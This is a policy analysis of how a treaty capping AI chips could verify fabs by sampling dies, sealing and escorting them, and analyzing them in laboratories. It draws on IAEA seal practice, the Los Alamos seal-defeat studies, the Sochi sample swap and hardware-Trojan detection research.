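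That finding did not end the argument either. FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank, highlighted a Wall Street Journal report in which US officials said the particles probably came from past weapons work. Even a sample with a sound chain of custody may contain too little evidence to show what happened at a site.

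The more serious interference probably came before the sampling. The IAEA first asked for access to the location in February 2012 and completed its sampling there in September 2015. Between those dates, satellite images showed workers replacing walls and part of the roof of the main building, demolishing five other structures, and scraping the ground over a large area. The IAEA concluded that this activity had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

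A fab operator would need much less time, because it could finish a complete run of decoys in a few months. A chip treaty should therefore set a deadline for handing over samples and treat a missed deadline as a failure to verify.

Cameras would still be useful at a fab if the inspectorate controlled them and they were running before anybody chose a sample. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as more effective than remote video, partly because an operator could stage the scene or fake the feed with AI. Footage also takes a lot of work to review. Rokkasho has about 70 camera surveillance systems, and Ehinger and Johnson say inspectors spend too much time on the footage even with improved software. A camera above a fab's track would mainly record closed containers, so it would be most useful for showing when somebody opened one in the wrong place.

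### Recognizing a wafer by its physical features

An engraved number is easy to copy because it is made to be read. Random differences between wafers are much harder to reproduce. Under a microscope, one wafer's surface has a slightly different texture from another's. Two dies printed from the same mask also differ in the roughness of their edges and slightly in how their layers line up. Inspectors could record some of these features as a "fingerprint" and ask the laboratory to measure them again before stripping the die.

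A working chip can also provide an electrical fingerprint. When the chip powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors often determine which. The pattern is mostly the same each time a given chip powers on, but it differs between chips. Some cells change with temperature or age, so the inspectors would have to accept an imperfect match. They would also need to make electrical contact with a die that has no package yet. An operator that makes its own chips might build a decoy with a circuit that replays a known pattern, which is a reason to prefer features that nobody designed.

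A fingerprint cannot show what happened to a wafer before the inspectors recorded it. If they record a wafer when the operator hands it over, a later match proves only that the laboratory has the same wafer, which may already have been a decoy. To guard against decoys, the inspectors would have to record every wafer before the operator could know which ones they would choose.

The best place to record a wafer's identity may be the scanner that prints its first layers. An instrument there could record each wafer's number, its fingerprint and the mask in use. A fab that makes 5,000 wafers a quarter would need about 55 new records a day, which should be manageable. Months later, inspectors who received wafer 14 of lot 83 could check that it was the same wafer that passed through the scanner under that number, with the declared mask. A decoy would also have to pass through the scanner, and the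 records would show if two wafers had the same number.

It is hard to find a feature of the wafer that survives the rest of production. New layers cover the front, while cleaning and etching can change the back, which a packaging plant may later grind away. The inspectorate might have to record a new fingerprint at several stages and link each to the one before. Each link would give an operator another opportunity to swap the wafer.

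Wrongly rejecting genuine wafers would do more damage than wrongly accepting decoys. If the comparison wrongly accepted one decoy in 100, the chance of detection with 60 samples would still be about 95 percent. If it wrongly rejected one genuine wafer in 100, 60 honest samples would produce at least one false alarm 45 percent of the time, and each time the operator would face an accusation. At one wrong rejection in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm would be about 0.6 percent.

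Error rates from a few chips in a university laboratory would predict these numbers poorly. The inspectorate would need to measure thousands of wafers from the fab's own process, before and after the steps that alter them, and pay a separate team to try to pass off decoys. The operator would have to cooperate in those trials and would learn much about how to defeat the method.

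## Can seals and escorts protect samples on the way to a laboratory?

Once inspectors have a wafer they believe is genuine, they have to keep control of it until the laboratory has finished with it. Seals can show whether anyone has accessed it in the meantime.

### What a seal has to do

A seal must show whether anyone has opened the container, and it must have an identity that nobody can copy, so that an intruder cannot break it, swap the contents and fit a new one. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) list both features among the IAEA's requirements and say that commercial loop seals do not meet the agency's standards.

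A seal can't protect a sample if the container has a loose back panel, because someone could reach the sample without disturbing the seal. Inspectors have to examine the container and the wire or cable that holds it shut as well as the seal, according to the IAEA's 2011 guide to its equipment. For some nuclear containers, the agency uses a laser to map the cracks, pits and dents in the surface. The map would show if somebody had cut through the wall and welded it up again. Inspectors used this method on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024.

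For decades the agency's standard seal was a coin-sized copper and brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Each cap has random scratches and smears of solder on the inside, which the agency photographs before the seal goes into the field. An inspector later cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. In 2009, inspectors removed 19,662 seals for checking and checked another 8,532 in place.

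The table shows how the main types work and which were giving way to newer models in the IAEA's report of August 2025.

| Seal | How inspectors check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Cut it off and compare the marks inside at headquarters | Gradually being phased out |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Photograph it on the spot and compare with reference photos | Replacing the metal cap |
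| COBRA fiber-optic seal | Shine light through a loop of plastic fibers and compare the pattern at the ends | In the agency's 2011 catalogue |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Send sound through the bolt and compare the echoes from metal discs inside | In the 2011 catalogue, for underwater use |
| Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) | Read its record of every opening and closing | Its replacement has begun |
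| Active Universal Asymmetric Seal | Read its electronic record | In eight facilities in four states |

The field verifiable seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and has no battery. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that an inspector takes three reference photos when attaching the seal, and a handheld device later takes new ones for comparison. This would suit chip samples well because laboratory staff could check the seal within minutes of delivery. With a metal cap, they would have to wait for headquarters to check it or open the case without knowing whether the seal was genuine.

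The EOSS sends a pulse of light around a fiber-optic loop about eight times a second and records the time of any break. If somebody opens the seal's housing, it erases the secret keys that prove its records are genuine. For a chip sample, the recorded times could show whether a case was open for two minutes at an airport or a whole night in a warehouse.

White and colleagues recommend periodically replacing both seals and seal designs, because an adversary who finds a weakness in a design can exploit it for as long as that design stays in use. The metal cap seal had been in use for over 45 years when they wrote. A chip inspectorate could start with the newer models when the IAEA has had a few years of experience with them.

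#### Two devices that fail differently

The IAEA often uses two independent devices to cover every plausible route to nuclear material that is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a welded cask. No single fault or method of tampering should defeat both devices. The pair can be two different kinds of seal, or a seal and a camera. The agency approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil in the year to June 2025.

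As with checks inside the fab, the benefit of using two devices depends on their independence. Suppose an intruder has a 20 percent chance of defeating each device unnoticed. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of defeating both is 4 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the intruder can bribe an official with access to both devices and their reference records, the overall chance rises to nearly 14 percent. Adding a third device under the same official would reduce it only slightly.

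For chips, the best supplement to a seal is probably a fingerprint of the die, which inspectors record before packing it. An intruder who copied the seal perfectly would still need a matching die. The host state can accept this more easily than a second camera because the record need not reveal the circuit's function.

### The Los Alamos tests

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years trying to defeat seals. An attempt counted as a success only if the team removed the seal and put it back, or replaced it with a counterfeit, without leaving evidence that the user would detect.

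In successively larger studies, the team defeated every seal it tested. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79 seals, and Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* covered 94, including electronic seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) demonstrated 289 attacks, including at least one successful attack on every seal tested. The totals overlap, so they should not be added together.

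*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest results, covering 244 seal designs. Half had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards.

| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies, first attack | $78 | $5 |
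| Cost of each later attack on the same kind of seal | $0.62 | $0.05 |

A person working alone could defeat most of the seals in about two minutes and all of them in about half an hour. More expensive seals were barely more secure, taking on average only 0.3 seconds longer to defeat for each extra dollar they cost. Expensive electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed visible signs of tampering.

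These results are a strong reason to doubt any plan that relies on a seal alone, but they do not show how likely a particular IAEA seal is to fail. The times assume that the attacker has practiced and is already alone with the container. Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. The published totals do not identify which of the 46 nuclear seals the IAEA used, and the field verifiable seal came later. The agency has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorizes, but publishes little about the results.

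Johnston was more optimistic about seals than the attacks' success rate suggests. About 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Most of these countermeasures were changes to how people install and check seals. Inspectors should compare each seal with a genuine one, know the likely attacks on that model, and practice spotting them. Users should also destroy old seals, because a counterfeiter can use the parts. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2002 that users almost never made such changes.

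Experience alone may not enable people to detect tampering. At a conference on seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with, and they did no better than chance. A chip inspectorate should therefore test its own receiving staff with packages that another team has secretly opened and closed again. The staff would need to catch about 300 of these in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 percent. If they caught all of the first 20, they could still be missing as many as 14 percent at the same confidence level.

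Johnston's team also tried to fix what it saw as the basic problem with most seals, which is that they have to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, giving the intruder time to hide it. The team's prototypes held a secret code and erased it as soon as they detected an opening. An intruder then has nothing to repair and has to guess the code, with a one in 65,536 chance of being right if the code is two bytes long. Reporting the code to headquarters also proves that somebody checked the seal. Johnston says unchecked seals are a common problem. A small device of this kind inside a sample case seems worth developing, but people who did not design it would need to test it by trying to defeat it.

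Negotiators may prefer weaker measures that are easier to adopt. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) accepts that such measures can be useful at first, because they are simple to agree on and get inspectors into a facility, where they can learn a lot from informal observation. But the parties may mistake these measures for real security or come to prefer them. This could easily happen with a chip treaty if both governments liked being able to announce that every sample had traveled under seal.

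### How Russia exchanged sealed samples at Sochi

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' urine samples with the help of a laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The case is probably the closest precedent for a state attacking a sample system from the inside.

Athletes gave urine under observation and divided it between two glass bottles, A and B. Each bottle's cap turned only one way, so that a laboratory would have to destroy the cap to open the bottle. The laboratory tested the A sample and kept the B sample sealed in case the athlete disputed the result. The bottles carried numbers instead of names. As designed, this system had most of the protections that the designers of a chip treaty would want: a witnessed sample, a reserve sample, uniquely numbered seals, coded labels and an accredited laboratory with foreign experts present.

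Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director, described to the *New York Times* in May 2016 how officials had defeated the safeguards. Selected athletes had supplied clean urine months before the Games. During the Games they photographed the forms that showed their bottle numbers and sent the pictures to officials, who could then tell whose sample was in each bottle. At night, laboratory staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the bottles away and brought them back open, with the caps intact. Staff replaced the urine and returned the bottles before morning. Rodchenkov estimated that they exchanged as many as 100 samples.

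#### What exposed the exchange

Nobody checking the seals during the Games reported a problem. The full story came out only because Rodchenkov left Russia and decided to talk. WADA then asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and his two reports in 2016 supported the main points of Rodchenkov's account.

McLaren could test Rodchenkov's story because the bottles had gone to a laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland, for long-term storage. His experts showed that someone could open the caps and reuse them, then looked for the marks this left. Among the 44 samples they examined, they found scratches inside the caps of B bottles belonging to 12 medal winners. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, which fitted Rodchenkov's statement that staff had added salt to make the clean urine match the original measurements. Two samples from female ice hockey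 players contained male DNA.

The evidence that the scheme existed was stronger than the evidence of who had benefited. The International Olympic Committee disqualified dozens of Russian athletes, but in February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the appeals of 28 of them because the evidence against each individual was insufficient. A chip treaty would have less difficulty with this because it would hold the state responsible for swapping samples, without needing to establish which employee had opened the case.

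#### What changed afterwards

WADA revoked the Moscow laboratory's accreditation in 2016, and new rules in force from 2018 gave WADA a clearer way to seek penalties against national organizations that broke the anti-doping code. The Swiss company that made the sample bottles also redesigned them. In January 2018, weeks before the next Winter Games, a laboratory in Cologne reported that it might be possible to open the newest model without leaving a trace, and the organizers went back to an earlier model. A new seal evidently needs testing by people who try to defeat it, both before it enters service and while it is in use.

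The state could still interfere with other evidence. WADA received a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017 and an official copy from Russia in 2019. Its investigators compared the two and found that somebody had deleted and altered records in the official copy before Russia handed it over. A chip laboratory should therefore send its images and records to at least one other place as it makes them, encrypted if the host state is worried about secrets.

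#### How far the case applies to chips

The bottles reached the laboratory safely and were exchanged afterwards. An escort who left after delivering a chip sample to the laboratory could not prevent a similar exchange. The seals, cameras and shared locks therefore have to cover the laboratory's storeroom as well, particularly at night. Accreditation cannot replace these safeguards, because it tests whether a laboratory can get the right answer but gives little assurance that its director will report it.

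The B sample failed as a safeguard because the same people held it in the same building as the A sample. Reserve dies should therefore leave the host state's control on the first day. The organizers of the Games were right to keep the used bottles, and a chip inspectorate should also keep every seal, bag and case until the period for disputes ends, which could take years.

In some ways chips would be easier to protect. The Sochi staff only had to match a few recorded properties of the urine, while a substitute die would have to match a recorded fingerprint. The scheme also depended on the host state running the laboratory, so it is weak evidence of the risk in a laboratory that belongs to the inspectorate or is in a third country. But a fab may already have a supply of decoys, while Russian officials had to collect clean urine from each athlete in advance.

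### Packing and sealing a chip sample

A 300-millimeter wafer is less than a millimeter thick and breaks easily. Fabs ship finished wafers in rigid plastic boxes that support them by the edges and hold up to 25. Smaller boxes hold single wafers. Cut dies travel in trays with a pocket for each die. The inspectorate should supply the boxes and trays and choose at random which ones to use, so that the operator cannot prepare one in advance.

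Static electricity can destroy a chip's transistors without leaving a visible mark. The laboratory could still image the circuit, because the wires and transistors would be in place, but it might not be able to run the chip or check its electrical fingerprint. The tray should therefore be made of a plastic that lets charge drain away slowly, and it should be sealed inside a metal-coated bag that shields it. Moisture and dust are smaller problems for a die that analysts will soon strip, but scratches or dirt could spoil the surface features that prove its identity.

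One possible arrangement has three layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer box or die tray | Prevents breakage and scratches | A passive seal from the inspectorate, applied in the cleanroom |
| Shielding bag | Keeps out static, moisture and dust | A welded seam that both sides photograph |
| Rigid case | Protects against knocks and delays entry | An electronic seal from the inspectorate and a different seal from the host state |

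The inspectors should put the first seal on the sample box before it leaves the cleanroom. If they waited until the box was outside, it would pass through a hatch unsealed, and somebody on one side of the wall would be unable to see it. If the operator objected that the seal would shed particles, the inspectors could put the seal in a clean sleeve.

The host state needs its own seal because it fears that the inspectorate will plant a forbidden die. Each side would mostly trust the seal it had made. Both should keep copies of the photographs and check all the seals together on arrival, so that neither can respond to a result it dislikes by falsely claiming that a seal was broken.

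The IAEA's sealed container for small samples is a better model than ordinary evidence tape. It is a plastic cartridge with a random swirl pattern formed during molding. Once an inspector has pressed the cover into place, a laboratory has to cut the cartridge open to reach the vial inside, and can compare the swirl with an image taken before the cartridge was used. A larger version could work the same way for a die tray. The agency's adhesive seal is meant for use of up to 24 hours, which is too short for most international deliveries.

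Having inspectors apply every seal could be expensive. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers seals for casks of spent fuel on their way to Sweden's planned repository. There would be about one shipment a day for decades, too many for IAEA inspectors to attend each one, so operators would apply and remove the seals themselves. Chip samples would travel less often, and sealing is a good opportunity to swap them, so inspectors should be present every time.

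### Escort or courier

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to send exported chips to an embassy by ordinary courier makes sense for checking that the chips still exist, but a sample that could show a treaty violation is a more valuable target. The package may spend hours in courier depots where the host state can gain access, and the Los Alamos results suggest that an intruder might need only minutes.

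Two escorts, one from each side, could carry the case in an aircraft cabin. A tray of dies weighs very little, and even a boxed wafer would fit in a large carry-on bag. Neither escort should be alone with the case, even during a delay or an overnight stop. If a round trip for two people cost $10,000 and each of ten fabs sent samples once a month, the escorts would cost $1.2 million a year. That seems affordable for a treaty covering plants that cost billions of dollars each.

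People have weaknesses too. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, criticizes the IAEA for doing no meaningful background checks on its employees and inspectors, and warns that an insider could defeat even well-designed seals. An escort can fall asleep, take a bribe or give in to a threat. A seal has none of these problems, but it cannot detect a stranger following the case through an airport. Escorts and seals therefore work well together, as long as the escorts do not carry spare seals or have access to the reference photographs.

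The inspectorate could send most routine samples by commercial courier and escort a random selection, chosen after packing. But once there is any suspicion about a fab, the inspectorate should escort every sample from that fab.

### Getting through customs

Border officials with no role in the treaty may want to open the case. To avoid this, customs officers could inspect the contents at the fab before the inspectors close the case, then add their own seal. The TIR Convention of 1975 similarly lets trucks cross borders under customs seals, usually without another search of the cargo. Airport security staff would also need advance notice and an agreed way to X-ray the case without opening it.

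The treaty could instead give samples the status of a diplomatic bag, which the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids states to open or detain. This would be simpler for the escorts but harder for the host state to accept, because the host could not check that the inspectors were taking only the agreed dies unless its representative watched the packing and stayed with the case.

Export controls are a more serious legal problem. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its rules can also apply to chips made abroad with American technology. A few dies on their way from Taiwan to a laboratory in Beijing might need a license, even without a sale. Images of the dies could also count as controlled technology. If each shipment needed separate approval, a government could delay the samples it was most worried about. The treaty should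 require a standing license for samples and results, limited to named laboratories and small quantities.

Customs paperwork could cause an avoidable delay. The usual document for temporary imports, the ATA carnet, is for goods that will leave the country again. It would suit the unused dies but not those the laboratory destroys, so the treaty should exempt samples from duty.

#### Delays for nuclear samples

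Nuclear inspectors have faced worse delays. A plutonium sample needs special packaging, a willing carrier and often permits from several countries. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, so waiting a few weeks for a permit could use up most of that time before analysis began. The agency values its portable method for uranium hexafluoride partly because it avoids "the constraints associated with shipment of samples", in the words of the August 2025 report.

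A die could probably travel from East Asia to Europe in a day or two with an escort, or two to four days with a courier. Disassembling it would take far longer, so the inspectorate can spend an extra day on joint checks and a safer route without adding much to the total time. It should still treat a long, unexplained wait in a customs warehouse as a warning sign, because the wait gives the host state time alone with the case.

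### What to do when a seal arrives damaged

Staff who will not analyze the sample should receive it while representatives of both sides watch. The staff would photograph and check the outer seals, read the electronic record, open the case, and check the inner seal against its reference. They would then compare the die's physical features with those recorded at the fab. They should store the sample only after these checks, under new seals and a lock from each side.

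Some seals will arrive damaged without any tampering. White and colleagues developed a seal that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed color early and four more did so when the team threaded the wire. Even the intact ones darkened within a few months at room temperature, enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. An inspectorate that accused operators of tampering after every such change would quickly lose their cooperation.

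The more cases inspectors divide the samples among, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Suppose each case has two seals, and each seal has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Sending 60 dies in 60 separate cases would carry a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Using a single case would reduce this to 2 percent, but an intruder who got into it could exchange all 60 dies. Four cases of 15 would be a reasonable compromise, with about an 8 percent chance of a false alarm.

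When a seal is damaged, the staff should stop, leave the case closed and tell both sides. What happens next should depend on the other evidence:

- If the inner seal is intact and the die matches its recorded features, the laboratory can analyze it and note the damage in its report.
- If the inner seal is damaged but the die still matches, the laboratory can go ahead only if both sides agree. Otherwise it should use a reserve die from the same wafer.
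- If the die does not match, somebody has probably exchanged it or mixed it up with another. The laboratory should preserve everything and ask for the reserve, and the inspectorate should open an investigation.

A damaged seal alone should never cancel the test. If it did, an operator who knew that a forbidden die was on its way to the laboratory could have someone cut the seal and then blame the airline. A reserve sample removes most of that incentive, provided it traveled by a different route and the host state cannot reach it.

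The inspectorate should also look for patterns across shipments. If 1 percent of shipments normally arrive with a damaged seal, the chance of three or more damaged seals in 20 shipments is about one in 1,000. Three in 20 from the same fab would justify escorts on every later trip and a new set of random samples, even if the operator had a plausible explanation for each damaged seal.

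## Are there laboratories that could analyze the chips in time?

Even if a die reaches the laboratory with its seals intact, its usefulness depends on how quickly the laboratory can analyze it. If a fab held finished wafers for two weeks before shipping them, a result within that time could stop a forbidden shipment. A result six months later could still support an accusation, but the chips would probably already be running in a data center.

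The time needed depends mostly on what the inspectors want to know. Laboratories already regularly identify the fab and manufacturing process that produced a die by measuring a few features in a tiny part of it. Confirming that the die is the declared product takes little extra work, because analysts only have to compare its layout with a reference. To rule out a small hidden change, they have to examine every part of the circuit that somebody could have altered, which may mean all of a large AI processor. The best-documented search for such changes covered only one or two square millimeters on each of four much older chips.

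### Who can take an advanced chip apart

TechInsights, based in Ottawa, has dominated the commercial side of this work for decades. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process behind the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, as N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology. The company has since reconstructed the manufacturing steps and the complete set of masks, according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Inspectors could use a similar analysis to check whether a fab's register lists as many masks as the chip needs.

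In June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced a competing laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, say that the firm spent about a year and a half building it and already earns money from taking apart data-center chips. They also say that TechInsights is up for sale and has invested too little in equipment. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) noted that there was no official confirmation. The construction time suggests that a treaty inspectorate with enough money and experienced staff could equip its own laboratory in about two years.

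*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that chipmakers also take chips apart, to find out why they failed or to support intellectual property lawsuits. A leading fab's failure-analysis laboratory is probably the best place to examine that fab's newest chips, because its staff know the process. But the operator owns that laboratory, and other chipmakers with such laboratories are the operator's competitors, so an inspectorate might find it easier to hire people from these laboratories than to rely on their results.

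The main American government network is the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a group of defense organizations whose laboratories look for weaknesses in hardware and software (GOMACTech, *JFAC Workshop*). The National Security Agency runs part of it and has defined three levels of hardware assurance for military chips (NSA, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*). The Defense Microelectronics Activity, also a US defense body, has taken apart undocumented chips to learn how to reproduce them. Battelle, a research contractor, lists electron microscopes, ion-beam imaging and sample preparation among its laboratory's equipment (Battelle, 2021). These groups have relevant skills, but they work for one government's defense programs and would have limited time for treaty samples.

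University groups publish the most detail. A team from Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck institute, working with a Belgian university and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, has searched chips made with technology as small as 28 nanometers. In *EVHA* (2022), Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues at the University of Florida set a goal of scanning a 4-by-4-millimeter, 22-nanometer chip in less than a day. They wrote that full reverse engineering could take months.

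Little pricing information is public. SemiAnalysis, for example, asks customers to contact its sales team about a custom teardown. Hours of microscope time are therefore a better basis for estimating what a treaty would need.

### Finding out which fab made a die

To identify a process, analysts cut thin slices through a few parts of the chip and photograph them with an electron microscope. They then measure pitches, the distances at which wires or parts of transistors repeat. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of two chips show why one number is not enough:

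| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next wiring layer | 38 nm | About 57 nm |

The two processes have the same gate spacing and nearly the same density, but their wiring is clearly different. A slice showing these wires can be less than a thousandth of a millimeter across. Analysts still need several slices, because they can misjudge what they have cut through. Ahmad and Wagner thought one of their slices showed part of the graphics processor until chemical analysis revealed it was memory.

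These dimensions would be hard for an operator to fake because they depend on how the whole production line works. But they identify the manufacturing process more reliably than the fab where a chip was made. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+3 process to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong. If both companies use it, inspectors may be unable to tell from pitches alone whether a die came from a declared SMIC fab or an undeclared Hua Hong one.

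#### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

An analysis of this kind exposed an apparent breach of American export controls in 2024. TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a processor that TSMC had made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 after the United States imposed sanctions. The Ascend 910B was widely seen at the time of the analysis as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company.

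A source told Reuters that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing anything, which prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department in early October (The Japan Times, 2024). TSMC said it had reported the matter after receiving a suspicious order for a similar chip (Li, *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*). The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese company affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining manufacturer Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after finding that its chips matched the one in the 910B, according to Chinascope.

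Huawei used Sophgo as a front to obtain millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). American regulators responded by requiring a license for sales of advanced dies to customers they had not vetted. In August 2026 the committee's chairman was still asking the regulators to confirm that chipmakers had to carry out these checks, because the government had stopped enforcing a related rule in 2025.

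For a treaty, the case is encouraging about what laboratories can do but less so about timing. One teardown was enough to show that TSMC had made the die, though linking it to Sophgo required TSMC's customer records. The discovery came at least nine months after deliveries began, and analyzing a single die could not show that there were millions more.

### Checking that a die is the declared product

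Size is a poor way to identify a die. The Kirin 9030 and its predecessor, the 9020, have almost the same area, but a photograph of the whole die shows that the newer chip has four medium-sized processor cores instead of three and six graphics units instead of four. Inspectors could compare such a photograph with one of a reference die. They could then choose a square millimeter of the sample at random, image it in detail and check it against the design file.

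Checking one randomly chosen spot on the die should expose a completely different design almost every time, because almost any part of that design would fail to match. It would rarely expose a small change. For example, it would miss an altered patch covering 1 percent of the die about 99 percent of the time.

The check also depends on an honest declaration. A die that inspectors took from TSMC's Sophgo orders would presumably have matched the design Sophgo had submitted. Inspectors would also have needed to compare it with Huawei's known chips or work out from its circuits what it could do. A treaty that capped all powerful AI chips would avoid part of this problem, because the die would count toward the cap regardless of who ordered it.

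Newer chips make the photograph less informative. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which has two stacked dies. The lower one holds mostly cache memory and input and output circuits. In the longer term, Huawei plans to split the same block of logic between stacked dies and bond them face to face. Analysts would then have to strip two sets of layers and work out how the halves connect. The dies would be easier to strip if inspectors took the wafers before bonding, but the inspectors would need a sample of each half and evidence that the fab joined those two designs.

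An inspectorate could count and measure the dies in a package before opening it by using X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray views. Ahmad and Wagner used this method to estimate the size of the memory dies in one version of the Kirin 9030. Reading the circuit itself with X-rays would still require a synchrotron.

### Searching for a small hidden change

The clearest test of this task is still the Bochum team's 2023 search for 40 changes in four chips, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues report chip by chip in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. A "red team" had added four cells and replaced six in each chip's design file. The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are.

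| Technology | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

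Added cells were easy to find because they put electrical connections where the design showed only filler. Replaced cells were harder, especially at 28 nanometers. The false alarms came to 517 among 3.4 million cells, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. (The university's press release, which gave a total of more than 1.5 million cells, seems to have understated the number.)

A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimeters. If it produced false alarms at the same rate per square millimeter as the 28-nanometer chip, it would produce about 300,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours. Software would have to do most of the checking, and inspectors would have to test how often the software dismissed a real change.

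#### Changes that the images cannot show

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyzed the same images in 2026 with a better method. The researchers located each cell's vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to reduce noise. They flagged a cell if its dots fitted another type better than the type named in the design. This method found all 40 changes, and on three of the four chips it raised fewer false alarms than the 2023 method.

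The same study found a more fundamental problem, which is that some cells that did different things had identical patterns of dots. There were five such pairs in the 28-nanometer cell library and one each in the 40- and 90-nanometer libraries. Many of the matching cells are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

This problem mostly did not arise in the 2023 test because the red team chose replacements at random. A knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look the same as the originals. The researchers designed a version of a small open-source processor in which two such swaps gave every program the highest level of access. They did not manufacture it, but they concluded that images like those from 2023 would not reveal the swaps, which needed no new wiring.

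Sharper images would help only partly, since the patterns are the same. The remaining differences may lie in the dopants, impurities that control how a transistor behaves. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that changed only dopants. It weakened a random number generator from 128 bits of security to 32, and the chip still passed its own tests. To detect such changes, analysts need good images of the contact layer, which the paper cites an estimate for: 16 times the cost of imaging a wiring layer. At that ratio, imaging this one layer would cost more than imaging all 14 wiring layers of the Kirin 9030.

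A cheaper option is to design chips that are easier to inspect. In the 28-nanometer example, the researchers excluded the nine cell types in the five pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, and the effects on speed and power were similarly small. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer look like anything in the approved design. A treaty that required a safety circuit on every chip could include this rule from the start. Somebody would first have to examine the cell libraries for leading AI chips, because the study covered nothing smaller than 28 nanometers. The researchers predict that smaller technologies will have more of these pairs.

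### How to shorten the wait

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and stripping them one at a time is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to speed this up, mostly by doing more of the work in parallel. The table applies them to a chip with 15 layers that matter, based on the Kirin 9030, which has 14 wiring layers plus the transistor layer.

| Method | Effect | Extra equipment | Dies destroyed |
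|---|---|---|---|
| Strip a separate copy down to each layer | All layers take as long as the slowest one | Up to 15 microscopes | 15 |
| Also image three copies of each layer at once | Less noise, with no extra wait | Up to 45 microscopes | 45 |
| Use many electron beams on each layer | Each layer takes less time | More complex microscopes | No extra |
| Image only selected regions | Time falls with the area | None | No extra |

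Forty-five dies would be three quarters of a wafer that holds 60. A laboratory that used one copy for each of 100 layers would need most of two such wafers. Using separate copies also works only if dies from the same wafer are identical. If the operator had altered only one of the 15 dies, the laboratory would see just one layer of the altered circuit, and the change might be in a different layer.

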